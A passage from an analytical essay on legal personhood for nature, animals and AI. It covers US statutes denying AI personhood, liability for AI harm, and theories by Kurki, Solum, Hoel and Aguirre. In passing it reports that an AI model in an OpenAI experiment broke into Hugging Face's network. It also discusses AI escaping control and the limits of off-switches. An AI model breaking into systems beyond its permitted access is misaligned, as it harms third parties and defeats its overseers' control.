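The legislators can avoid the contradiction by reading "the legal rights and obligations" as the full set a person normally has. Some of them seem to have meant this. Senator Michael Kennedy said that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to be functional without making it a person, and Brooks said that the legislature had enhanced the rights of lakes and streams before. But on this reading the statute forbids much less than either side supposed. A judge could apparently let an injured horse sue for damages, as long as she did not call it a person or give it all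 the other rights and obligations of one. Liebman asks where the limit would be, which the statute does not specify.

He also argues that "person means human" is circular, because it lists who is in the category without explaining what they have in common. This is not a problem in a statute, which can set the voting age at 18 without a theory of adulthood, but it is a problem when someone offers the definition as a reason, as Brooks did when he told the House "A person is a person, and a tree is not". Cupp does give a reason, the human capacity for making rules and contracts. Liebman thinks that this reason reduces to species membership once Cupp has to include human beings who lack the capacity. Cupp can still say that the capacity explains why the group has its status, but it no longer explains why a particular member does.

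Liebman reads the statutes as a way for people to define themselves against animals, nature and machines. He also thinks that calling something a nonperson makes violence against it easier to justify. The agriculture industry's role in Idaho gives this some support. But farmers in the other 48 states confine animals without a nonpersonhood statute, so the laws probably reflect an existing attitude more than they create one.

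### Bills about blame

By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah cast a combined 162 votes in favour and 5 against, while Democrats cast 3 in favour and 34 against. The newer bills focus on AI, and their sponsors talk more about who should pay when it causes harm.

Cody Maynard, a Republican in the Oklahoma House, filed House Bill 3546 in January 2026. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he says AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that a company whose self-driving car crashes should not be able to blame the software. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) also appeals to human dignity and the Declaration of Independence. By February, in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he was combining the two reasons,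 saying the bill keeps rights with people and stops anyone from using AI to avoid accountability.

The bill seems to have stalled. LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026) dates its engrossment, the preparation of the House's final text, to 24 March, and Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists its placement on the general order of business on 21 April as the last action. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations, and reported that Maynard, who can run only eight bills a year, hoped to bring back some of his ideas in new bills.

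Public Radio Tulsa also lists Washington, South Carolina and Missouri among the states where lawmakers have proposed or passed something similar. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, Kentucky, made the latest proposal. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that her bill would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

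California's Assembly Bill 316 addresses blame for harm from AI without mentioning personhood. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

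| State | Stage | What it excludes from personhood | What it does about blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Nature, AI, animals, objects | Nothing |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | The same, in more detail | Nothing |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Bill, introduced 2025 | AI | Makes owners, users or developers liable |
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Apparently stalled, 2026 | AI and inanimate objects | The sponsor's stated aim |
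| Kentucky | Proposal, September 2026 | AI | Bars AI as a shield from criminal liability |
| California (AB 316) | In force since January 2026 | Nothing | Bars the defence that AI acted autonomously |

Maynard's fear has some basis. If an AI system were a person with debts of its own and almost no money, its developer might leave the victims of a crash to sue the software. Denying the system personhood prevents that, but it does not make the developer pay. When a branch falls on a passer-by, the landowner usually has to pay only if he was careless, although a tree is not a person. Employers usually have to pay for the harm their employees do at work, even though those employees are persons. The law therefore needs a separate rule to decide who pays, whether or not AI is a person.

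A real case shows the gap. In 2024 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to simulated characters, sued the company behind it. Maynard says that his bill would make companies answer for what chatbots tell children. But as Ehrett recounts, the company did not claim that its chatbot was a person. It argued that the Constitution protects speech whatever its source, including speech by corporations. A state law against AI personhood would not have removed that defence. (In May 2025 the judge said that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, without ruling that it was not.)

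### Rules that ignore the evidence

Idaho's and Utah's statutes exclude AI from personhood by name and set no condition that evidence could meet. Even if nearly all researchers agreed that a certain AI system could suffer, judges would have to read the statutes the same way they do now. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican who sponsored Ohio's bill, wants this result. In Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, he says there should be no question about AI's legal status "no matter how sophisticated" it becomes.

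This makes the statutes very poor evidence of what the excluded beings are like:

1. A rule is evidence about whether something can suffer only if lawmakers would probably have written a different rule had the facts about its suffering been different.
2. Idaho's lawmakers wrote the same rule for dogs, which can suffer, and for tractors, which cannot.
3. So the rule is no evidence about whether AI can suffer.

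Idaho's legislators presumably knew that dogs can suffer, because the state's cruelty law forbids people to torture them. The state's personhood statute excludes both animals and AI, so anyone who infers from it that AI has no moral status would have to say the same about dogs.

Whether a rule should take evidence of sentience into account depends on the rule's purpose. A liability rule can reasonably ignore it. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay when it bites someone, and nobody asks the court to consider what the dog felt. California's rule also ignores such evidence. Even if AI turned out to be sentient, it would still make sense to stop a company from blaming its own product, and requiring expert evidence on consciousness at the start of every crash lawsuit would be a nuisance.

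Excluding animals and AI by name can be a fault in a rule about who gets protection. A defender of the Idaho statute can say that courts and businesses need a fixed answer now, and that legislators can amend the law if the science changes. That is reasonable as long as other laws can protect those excluded in the meantime, as cruelty laws do for dogs. AI has no such law, and it is unclear whether Utah's statute would let a city or an agency create a modest protection of that kind. It would if "legal personhood" means the whole set of a person's rights, but if any single right counts, the statute would block the protection however strong the evidence for it had become.

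Another problem with Ohio's bill is that it makes a factual claim. It declares AI systems to be "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and says that nobody may consider them conscious. This may well be true of every current system, but legislation can't ensure that it stays true. Ehrett points out that the bill also defines AI so broadly that it seems to cover everything from calculators upwards. He supports the bill's aims but thinks this language backfires, since no legislature has felt the need to declare that hammers and hatchets are not persons. Separate clauses make owners, users or developers liable for harm, and stop AI from holding property or running companies. These would work just as well without the sentence about sentience.

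## Artificial systems and the conditions they could meet without a mind

Legislators who want to deny AI legal personhood have a reason to exclude it by name, as Idaho and Utah did, because an AI system might pass the more general tests. For example, a machine that feels nothing could pass the duty test, which elephants and chimpanzees fail even though they can suffer.

Suppose a state allows an AI system that runs a fleet of delivery vans to register under its own name, with a bank account and an insurance policy. One of the vans knocks down a cyclist. A court orders the system to pay damages, the insurer pays, and next year's premium goes up. Because accidents now cost it money, the system starts sending its vans down quieter streets. The case for calling it a legal person runs like this:

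1. Anything that can bear legal duties passes the duty test.
2. Something can bear legal duties if the law assigns them to it, it can pay when it breaks them, and it adjusts its conduct to them.
3. The van system meets these conditions.
4. It could meet them without feeling anything.
5. So something that feels nothing can pass the duty test.

A defender of the test will object to step 2. The judges in the case of Tommy the chimpanzee required legal persons to accept responsibilities and answer for what they do, and the defender might say that the van system only reacts to prices. But those judges also said that companies pass the test, and a company has no understanding of its duties beyond that of its staff. The defender can reply that having staff is what sets a company apart from the van system. Chesterman argues that a company's decisions trace back to human beings, while an AI system's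 actions may be opaque even to the people who built it. This reply would exclude the van system, but it would also turn the duty test into a requirement that every legal person's decisions trace back to human beings, which is close to the species criterion.

### Value, responsibility and commerce

People who ask whether an AI system should be a legal person may have different concerns. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) separates three contexts. The ultimate-value context concerns whether the system is valuable in itself and so deserves protections like those of a child. The responsibility context concerns whether courts could hold the system liable or punish it. The commercial context concerns buying, selling and owning property.

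Only the ultimate-value context is about moral status. Kurki says that if an AI system has ultimate value, people can owe duties to it, and it could be a passive legal person, as an infant is. A system without ultimate value could still be a legal person if it could bear duties or manage property. He also imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people think the robots feel pain. If the robots have ultimate value, the act gives them rights, but he doubts that it makes them legal persons, just as a cruelty law doesn't make a dog a legal person.

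In the responsibility context, Kurki describes a trading system that weighs the profits of insider dealing against the chance of getting caught. A large enough fine would change the result, and so might a threat to disable the system, since it cannot pursue its goals when it is off. Neither sanction requires the system to be afraid. Legislators could even impose duties on AI systems without giving them rights, which Kurki compares to the criminal liability of slaves in the American South. That liability protected owners and third parties. The comparison holds only for the structure of the law, because Amy, the enslaved woman convicted of stealing a letter, could suffer in prison, while nobody has to suppose that a disabled trading program suffers.

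Kurki argues against simply requiring programmers to build systems that cannot break the law, because some would refuse and a breach can sometimes benefit everyone. In his example, a hotel owner moves a family of four across the road, at a 30 percent discount, so that a party of twelve can have the whole hotel.

An AI system's inner life matters least in commerce. A steel merchant who contracts with the system needs to know that it will behave as agreed. Kurki allows that a moral contract might require real understanding, but says that a legal one does not.

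### Solum's trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked what the law would require before an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit and has a legal duty to do it carefully and honestly. He said that no program at the time had capacities that would justify serious judicial inquiry. In his scenario, people begin by taking a program's advice on investments and come to follow it almost every time. Eventually someone sets up a trust with no human trustee.

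If the program mismanaged the money, it might be unable to repay the beneficiaries. Solum answers that it could be insured. The objection that a trustee needs judgment is harder to meet, because no trust deed foresees everything. A program may hold shares perfectly well until a grandson turns 25, but if the deed allows early payment in an emergency, someone has to decide whether his gambling debt is one. Even so, this objection is about what the program can do, not whether it feels anything.

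In Solum's other thought experiment, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake. Consciousness and feelings are hard to ignore in that case because the claim is about what people owe the AI, whereas a trustee's powers exist to benefit other people.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The proposal concerned who pays for damage and who can deal with third parties, and it did not depend on any claim that robots matter morally.

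Hundreds of AI and robotics experts nevertheless signed an open letter against it. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that opposes AI personhood, they called legal personality for robots inappropriate "whatever the legal status model". The European Union did not adopt the idea. Its later AI Act instead treats AI as an object of regulation and leaves responsibility with people and firms, as the Slovak blogger Lopušek points out in *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?*.

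Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected to such proposals in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Chesterman cites them for the problem of the penniless defendant, which also worried the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill: a manufacturer could leave an injured pedestrian to sue a self-driving car that owned nothing. Companies have already tried something similar without any statute to help them. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, recalls that Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. (The tribunal was unimpressed, and the airline had to pay.)

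Legislators could ensure that the car can pay for an injury by refusing to register any AI system without enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do. But the insurance would then protect the pedestrian, and most countries already require car insurance without treating cars as legal persons. Personhood would be more useful where nobody can find an owner, for example if a developer went out of business and its software kept trading. Bryson and her co-authors' objection is about legal policy, and it would be just as strong if the car could suffer, because the pedestrian would still go unpaid.

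### Model, copy or character

Anyone who wants to register an AI system as a person has to decide what to register. A model is a very large file of numbers that developers produce by training. Computers can run many copies of it at once, each with its own conversation or task. Each copy usually plays a character, such as a helpful assistant with its own name and manner, and a user can often ask the same copy to play a different one.

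| If the person is | What happens to rights | What happens to penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One person holds them, however many copies are running, and it may be on both sides of a contract | Disabling it also stops copies that did nothing wrong |
| A running copy | A developer can create thousands of new right-holders in an afternoon, and closing a session may end one | The copy may be gone before the trial, and an identical one can take its place |
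| A character | They follow the name that customers know, even if the developer changes the model behind it | The developer can retire the name and keep using the model |

According to Schneier, a poorly controlled experiment at OpenAI in July 2026 ended with its AI model breaking into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A court that wanted to punish the AI would have to choose between disabling the copies that took part, which their developer could replace, and disabling the model itself, which might be doing useful work elsewhere.

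For liability and trade, legislators can stipulate what counts as a single legal entity. One person can already set up a hundred companies, which is workable because each has its own registered name and assets. A statute could likewise treat everything that runs under one registration number as a single debtor.

Registration cannot settle moral status. If each running copy of a system could suffer, registering them all under one number would not reduce the number of sufferers, just as listing the five elephants in Colorado as a single herd would not have changed how many there were.

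### Persons that law makes and persons that law recognises

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish two kinds of legal person, which they think writers on AI often confuse. Fictional persons, such as companies, are "constituted" by law. ("Fictional" here means "made", from the Latin, not unreal.) Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, exist before the law recognises them. The United Nations calls this recognition legal identity. It normally begins when officials register a birth and ends with a death certificate, and it brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery.

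They hold that nothing can be both kinds of person. When the law makes a river a person, they say, the legal person is really an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. A parliament can create or abolish the organisation by statute, but not the river.

Alexander and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the law is coherent as a whole. Every court or legislature that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as legal objects, which the researchers think may be manageable for now. They expect more trouble when people want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or emancipate them, since none of this is possible with a legal object. They tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems, if these are "suitably advanced" and "suitably individuated". The second condition brings back the problem of counting, because legal identity requires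 a way to tell how many systems there are.

The distinction matters when inferring moral status from legal status. Making an AI system a fictional person would be no evidence that it matters morally, because legislators create such persons for convenience. Granting it legal identity would be some evidence, if legislators had examined what the system is like. But they could also grant it for the sake of coherence. If they recognised companion robots because thousands of customers wanted to marry them, the decision would reflect the customers' wishes and provide very little evidence about the robots themselves.

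### A company around the machine

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), by the independent researcher Karsten Brensing, proposes using company law for AI systems while leaving their moral status open. An AI system would work through an operating company set up for a particular purpose, which could own assets, make contracts and appear in court. A holding company controlled by human beings would sit above the operating company and be ultimately liable. The arrangement could be undone, and a pilot using limited companies in the EU is in preparation.

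Brensing's scheme deals only with how people organise responsibility, not with what they might owe the AI. It also addresses the problem of a defendant who cannot pay, because victims can pursue the holding company.

His argument for needing the scheme is less convincing. He says that holding owners responsible works only while humans really control the AI, and that future systems may escape that control. But if the people in the holding company really control the AI, existing law can hold them responsible, and if they do not, their control exists only on paper. The best defence of the scheme is that it keeps the AI's money and contracts in one place, where a court can find and seize them.

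Delaware is considering a bolder version. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a draft bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which could own property, make contracts and litigate in its own name without directors or staff. A human or another company would provide the capital and have limited liability, while an AI agent managed the business. State officials would admit companies to a 30-month trial, in which the AI would have to check its plans against built-in limits and keep detailed logs. The legislature returns in January 2027.

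Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could own as well as run. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) recounts his exchange with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who objected that a machine cannot go to prison, so there would be nobody to hold accountable. Milei replied that personhood would make AI easier to govern, because the authorities could fine such a company, seize its assets or dissolve it. Lopušek, who read the draft bill, says it still requires a human administrator, so Milei's description may go further than the bill does.

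Kurki's point about sanctions partly supports Milei, since a fine can influence a system that fears nothing. But critics of the Delaware bill cited by Fasken point out that money is only part of what restrains people in business. Managers also worry about their jobs and reputations, and most have a conscience.

In the Delaware and Brensing schemes, the legal person is the company, and the AI only runs it. If the AI could suffer, the company's right to sue over an unpaid invoice would not help it. Dissolving the company would not necessarily harm the AI either, since the same model might be running several other companies.

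### Hoel and Aguirre on consciousness

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, have made one of the most detailed cases against AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, consider whether AI could be a natural person, as human beings are, or a juristic person, as companies are. Their argument about natural personhood is roughly this:

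1. Human beings deserve natural personhood because each is a rational, enduring subject of experiences that can be good or bad.
2. So an AI system would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time, has strongly positive or negative feelings, and belongs to a particular self.
3. Current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, given their architecture.
4. Even if they are conscious, it is the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and the swarm-like way in which they now run makes this worse.
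5. So current AI systems do not deserve natural personhood.

This part of their case is about moral status and, unlike the Idaho statute, can change with the evidence. Hoel (2026) says in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that it would be wrong to rule AI out merely because it runs on silicon. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) go further in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* and argue that machines are not the kind of thing anyone can grant or deny rights to.

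Step 1 is doubtful as a description of existing law. Courts do not test human beings for consciousness or reason, and a newborn or a man in a permanent coma is a natural person. Hoel and Aguirre can reply that they are explaining why human personhood deserves recognition, not how courts identify it. That is reasonable, but they would then have to drop "rational", or the objection about infants would apply to them too.

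Step 4 is a good reason to doubt that a swarm of short-lived copies is a person, but it does little to show that nothing in the swarm matters morally. If one copy could feel pain for ten seconds, that would be bad for whatever felt it, even if no lasting self remembered it. A mouse probably has little sense of its own life story, yet people still object to torturing one. Hoel concludes that current AI cannot deserve "human-like moral status", which leaves room for a lesser kind. If copies can suffer, their large number makes the problem bigger.

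Step 3 depends on unsettled science, but some advocates of rights for future AI agree with the conclusion about present systems. Alexander and Simon (2026) judge in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that today's large language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood. They disagree with Hoel and Aguirre mainly about how the law should prepare for systems that might meet those criteria.

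### Hoel and Aguirre on control

The argument against juristic personhood is that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Hoel says that the purpose of rights is freedom from control, so giving them to AI means giving up control over it. If AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters. People see a chatbot as human more easily than they do a company, and a chatbot can argue for its own rights, so a few rights would be used to demand more. AI could gain rights faster by running companies, which have collected many over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections.

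All of this concerns legal policy. A voting bloc of a billion copies would be a disaster for human voters whether or not the copies felt anything, so the danger is not evidence that they do or don't. Accordingly, Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers should avoid two separate dangers: AI that threatens humanity and the mistreatment of AI that merits moral consideration.

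Hoel's claim about what rights are for is too broad. A baby has many rights even though her parents decide where she sleeps, what she eats and when she goes out. Similarly, a right not to suffer cruelty does not give its holder control over anyone's money.

Even if an AI system had a right to continued existence, the law may still allow people to switch it off. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would permit a mandatory off-switch for AI systems that were natural persons, because courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety. The switch would suspend the system and save its state, so that it could run again after a review. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They add that a system with rights might accept suspension more readily than one that expected deletion, though this is a prediction about machines that do not exist. Their legal argument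 is stronger than the practical one, because a suspension authorised by a court helps only if the switch works and no other copy is running.

The law can easily prevent copies of an AI system from voting by granting them legal personhood without the right to vote. Companies are legal persons and cannot vote, however many one owner registers. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes this "thin" personhood from the "thick" personhood of citizens.

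Hoel and Aguirre would answer that thin personhood expands, and American companies are their best evidence. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects corporate spending on political speech, so a state legislature that created AI companies might not be able to keep them out of politics. The rights would belong to the company and not to its AI manager, but the manager could still exercise them, just as the chief executive of a car company can close factories he does not own. In an AI company, there might be no human in a position to stop the manager.

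Several of their recommendations follow from these worries. They want natural persons to control AI systems, the systems to be registered, and the systems' decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. Legislators could adopt these rules without taking a view on consciousness.

Under their proposal for "qualiaphobic" AI, developers would choose neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which Hoel says would make it morally consistent to deny them personhood. He evidently thinks denying personhood to a conscious system could wrong it, so he does not treat the legal classification as settling the moral question. But the proposal works only if researchers can tell which networks lack consciousness. If they mistake a conscious network for one that lacks consciousness, people will be unusually confident that it cannot suffer when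 it can.

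## Dividing legal personhood into separate rights and duties

The campaigns for elephants and the company schemes for AI both concern legal personhood, but they seek very different things. Delaware's draft bill would let a company run by an AI own property and go to court, while the elephants' lawyers wanted only a move to a sanctuary. Kurki's Bundle Theory allows for this difference because it divides legal personhood into separate rights, powers and liabilities, which he calls incidents. A legal person has many of these incidents. Having one right is not enough, so a cruelty law does not make a dog a legal person, and the theory avoids the discrepancy problem.

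Kurki models this on ownership, which many lawyers also explain as a bundle. A landlord who has let a flat cannot simply move into it, and the owner of a protected house cannot knock it down, but both are still owners. Similarly, someone can lack one or two incidents of legal personhood and still be a legal person.

### The incidents

Kurki calls some incidents passive because holding them requires no action, so even a newborn can have them. They include strong protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, and the status of something nobody can own. A passive person can also benefit from special rights, which are held against particular people, usually because of a contract.

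The remaining passive incidents are remedies. Standing means that a court will hear a claim made in the holder's name. Victim status means that the holder can count as a victim in criminal law, and the capacity to undergo legal harm means that whoever injures the holder may owe them compensation. If a driver hits a baby, for example, the baby's representative can sue in her name, and any compensation belongs to her.

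The active incidents require some ability to act. Legal competences let a person make contracts, bring lawsuits and manage her other rights without a representative. Legal responsibility, which Kurki calls onerous legal personhood, means courts can hold her liable for what she does.

No single incident is enough for legal personhood. Hermansson (2023) points out in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood* that a Swedish company can have some rights and duties before it is registered, although Swedish law does not yet count it as a legal person. According to Kurki, no single incident is necessary either. A baby has no legal competences and a company has no body to protect, but both are legal persons.

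The incidents still depend on one another. An order to pay damages is useless if the defendant cannot own money. A right to property does little for someone without standing to sue, because she has to hope that somebody else will sue the thief. Folková (2024) reports in *Beyond Dualism(s)* that Kurki therefore treats the incidents as one bundle, because they meet the needs of Western societies only in combination.

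### Both person and thing, or neither

Kurki also redefines legal things, which are traditionally defined as whatever is not a person. He defines a thing as something that people can own. Since ownership, like personhood, is a bundle, something can be a thing to a limited extent.

Being a person and being a thing are then separate, so an entity can be either, both or neither. An ordinary adult is only a person, and a teaspoon is only a thing. A company is both, since it owns property and its shareholders can sell it. Amy, the enslaved woman in the mail theft case, was also both, while a medieval outlaw was neither.

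This weakens some familiar arguments about animals. If a company can be both owned and a person, the fact that a zoo owns an elephant shows that she lacks one incident of personhood, but does not prove that she lacks them all.

### An infant, a company, an elephant and an AI agent

The table applies Kurki's list to four cases, assuming law roughly like that of an American state today. The AI agent is a program that can carry out tasks such as booking travel or ordering supplies without step-by-step instructions.

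| Incident | Infant | Business company | Zoo elephant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Yes: killing or injuring her is a serious crime | No: it has no body, and its owners may dissolve it | Very little: cruelty laws forbid some treatment, but the zoo may confine her | No: its operator may delete it |
| Benefiting from special rights | Yes: a guardian can make contracts in her name | Yes: it is a party to its own contracts | No: she cannot be a party to a contract | No: its deals are made for a person or company |
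| Owning property | Yes: she can inherit a house | Yes: it can own its offices and equipment | No: even her food belongs to the zoo | No: any money it manages belongs to someone else |
| Not being owned | Yes: nobody can own a human being | No: its shareholders can sell it | No: the zoo owns her | No: its software and computers have owners |
| Standing | Yes: a representative can sue for her | Yes: it sues in its own name | No: she cannot be a party to a case | No: the law treats it as an object |
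| Victim status | Yes: she can be the victim of an assault | Yes: it can be the victim of a fraud | Generally no: cruelty to her is a crime, but she has no victim's role in the trial | No: sabotage is a crime against its owner |
| Undergoing legal harm | Yes: damages for her injuries are hers | Yes: it can claim for its losses | No: any compensation goes to the zoo | No: any compensation goes to its owner |
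| Legal competences | No: she needs a representative | Yes: it acts through its directors and staff | No: she cannot understand legal transactions | No: it can place an order, but only on someone else's behalf |
| Legal responsibility | No: she cannot answer for her actions | Yes: it can owe damages and fines | No: a claim for damage would be against the zoo | No: a claim would be against its developer, owner or user |

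Some entries simplify the law. A trust for an animal's benefit comes close to giving it a special right, and American companies have some constitutional protections, but not bodily ones. An AI agent's column would not change if it managed a company under a scheme like Delaware's, because the incidents would belong to the company.

### Interests and abilities

The infant and the freight company each have seven of the nine incidents, but only five in common. If the number of incidents measured moral status, the two would matter equally. Anyone who infers moral status from legal status therefore has to say which incidents are evidence of it. The company's power to make contracts seems irrelevant. Protection of life and body is a better candidate, but legislators can withhold it from a being that needs it, as they did from enslaved people.

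The columns for the elephant and the AI agent are almost identical, but for different reasons. An elephant can suffer, and her interests include moving about and having company. She would benefit from protection of her body and liberty, and from standing if a representative could sue for her, but not from the power to sign contracts. An AI agent can already compare prices and place orders, so some competences and liabilities might suit its abilities whether or not it feels anything. Protecting its existence for the agent's own sake makes sense only if deletion could be bad for it.

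Legislators can ask which protections fit a being's interests and which powers and liabilities fit its abilities, rather than whether it is a person. The two answers may differ greatly. Separating the questions makes compromise easier, because someone who thinks it absurd for an elephant to own a house can still support giving her a representative in court. Some legal systems have created intermediate categories along these lines.

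But dividing personhood makes it easier to impose duties without granting rights. An act of Congress made Amy liable to prison, for example, while Virginia law kept her the property of her owner. The older all-or-nothing rule would at least have forced the prosecutor to argue that she was a person with rights as well as duties. It might equally have led the judges to decide that she had neither, so it offered no reliable protection. The danger remains, though, and legislators who divide personhood need a separate reason for each right or duty they leave out.

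### Legal persons and legal subjects

Kurki keeps the formal definition for a broader category, the legal subject, which includes anything that has a legal right or duty. If a cruelty law gives elephants rights, they are legal subjects, but they have too few incidents to be legal persons. He describes this as a partial compromise between his theory and the formal view.

A being can also be a subject of one area of law and not another. Animals are not subjects of contract law. A baby is a passive subject of it because a contract can be in her name, but her representative has to carry out any duties under it. An adult is also an active subject, since she chooses her own contracts and decides whether to sue over them.

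Kurki distinguishes six positions in Finnish criminal law. One is having interests that the law protects, which is true of beings and entities such as humans, companies, foetuses and animals. Another is the procedural role of the victim, which does not automatically come with legal protection. Nordic lawyers call the victim "the one who owns the case". The other four are being able to commit a crime, to consent to an act that would otherwise be a crime, to stand trial as a defendant, and to make decisions in the proceedings. Kurki classes being a defendant as passive because someone who was sane when he committed a crime but has since lost his mind can still be one.

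This vocabulary would make the reports about Sandra the orangutan more accurate. Judge Liberatori called her a *sujeto de derecho*, or subject of rights. Hermansson notes that the South American courts that ruled in favour of apes and monkeys used this expression instead of the usual terms for natural and juristic persons, and he questions whether the animals became legal persons. In Kurki's terms, Sandra was a legal subject but had too few rights to be called a person.

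Fasel objects that civil-law countries largely treat "legal subject" and "legal person" as synonyms, so Kurki is asking their lawyers to change a long-standing habit. That is a fair objection to the terminology, but lawyers still need some way to distinguish an animal with one or two rights from a child with the full set of passive incidents.

### Fuzzy borders

The most obvious objection to the Bundle Theory is that nobody can say how many incidents make a legal person. Folková finds no clear minimum in Kurki's work, and Kurki accepts that the borders are fuzzy. But courts often have to answer yes or no, even if legal personhood is a matter of degree. Hermansson describes a 2021 case in which an appeal board of the European Patent Office rejected applications naming an AI called DABUS as the inventor, because DABUS was not a "person with legal capacity".

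A defender of the theory can answer that courts rarely have to decide whether something is a legal person in general. The patent board had to decide whether DABUS could be an inventor under its rules. The Colorado judges had to decide whether elephants could use one statute, not whether they could own land or sign contracts. Judge Wilson took much the same approach in the case of Happy the elephant.

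Lawyers already use some concepts that have no fixed minimum requirements. Hermansson mentions the Swedish concept of an employee. Courts consider several factors, such as whether the worker must do the job personally and whether she may work for others, and no single factor is decisive. Borderline cases lead to litigation, but most people know whether they are employees.

Hermansson thinks a concept of this kind is still of little use to lawyers, because they cannot infer much from it. Suppose a bank learns that a new customer is a legal person. If no incident is necessary for personhood, the bank cannot conclude that the customer can own the money in the account. It can check the statute under which the customer is registered, but then it has learned nothing useful from the word "person".

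### Fasel on simplicity

The Bundle Theory is also much more complicated than the view it replaces. Kurki replies, in a passage Fasel quotes, that a simpler explanation is better only if all other things are equal. Fasel thinks they nearly are, because his own single condition, holding fundamental rights, correctly sorts most beings into persons and non-persons. He adds that partial personhood is not a new idea, since Gary Francione pointed out in 1995 that the law regarded slaves as both persons and property.

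In the table, Fasel's condition roughly corresponds to the first row together with standing. The infant meets it, but the elephant and the AI agent do not. The condition suits the elephant cases, where advocates mainly want liberty and a way to enforce it. It is less useful for the company, whose personhood consists largely of making contracts, owning things and paying its debts. Fasel can count the right to property as fundamental, but that still leaves out the company's liabilities, which matter to its creditors.

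Fasel also questions whether there is only one bundle. He suggests that legal personhood may be a family of statuses that resemble one another, with no feature common to all of them. His best evidence is a 2020 decision by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court about a citizens' initiative to give primates fundamental rights. Switzerland's civil code defines legal persons as holders of private-law rights and duties. The court held that this definition does not apply throughout Swiss law, and it did not rule out public-law rights for primates.

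If the New York judges had granted habeas corpus to Tommy the chimpanzee, Fasel could have called him a person for the purposes of habeas corpus. According to Fasel, Kurki seems to prefer "subject of habeas corpus", because Tommy's position would still have been very different from that of a human being or a company. Tommy would have had the same rights under either description, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Fasel's term is closer to how American lawyers talk, but Kurki's is less likely to make newspaper readers think that Tommy also had a human being's other rights.

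The theories differ more over why the incidents belong together. Kurki groups them because they work together, but Fasel replies that this doesn't explain what they are supposed to achieve. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, similarly complains that Kurki's earlier book never explains what lawyers need the concept of legal personhood for. The link between liability and property partly answers this, since a trader needs both. It is harder to see why protection from assault must accompany either.

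### Hermansson's core

Hermansson accepts that having rights and being a legal person are different things, although he thinks Kurki's case for this relies on rather marginal examples, such as American slaves and pet trusts. His objection is to the claim that no incident is necessary:

1. If legal personhood is a cluster, no single incident is necessary for it.
2. Every legal person in existing law has some form of standing, can benefit from special rights and can own property.
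3. So these incidents seem to be necessary.
4. So legal personhood is not a cluster.

The weak point is step 3. Every legal person may have these incidents today without this being part of what "legal person" means, just as every American president so far has been a man. Kurki describes a possible future in which animals are full legal persons but own nothing. Hermansson replies that lawyers gain little from a concept designed for imaginary cases if it obscures the real ones. He also sees no point in creating a person whose rights no one can enforce.

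He is persuasive about standing, since rights that no court will uphold are of little use. His argument is less convincing for property. Suppose a legislature gave elephants an enforceable right to live in a sanctuary and a representative who could sue for them, but no property. They would have gained most of what people usually mean by animal personhood. Similarly, a wife under coverture lost her movable goods to her husband, but it seems better to call her personhood incomplete than to say she had none.

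Hermansson proposes that a legal person must be able to acquire, hold and transfer property, be liable for broken agreements and damage, and take part in the legal proceedings that these require, through a representative if necessary. Other incidents of personhood, such as protection of the body and victim status, are common but optional. This definition includes companies, infants and the Hindu idols that can own property in India, and excludes animals and foetuses.

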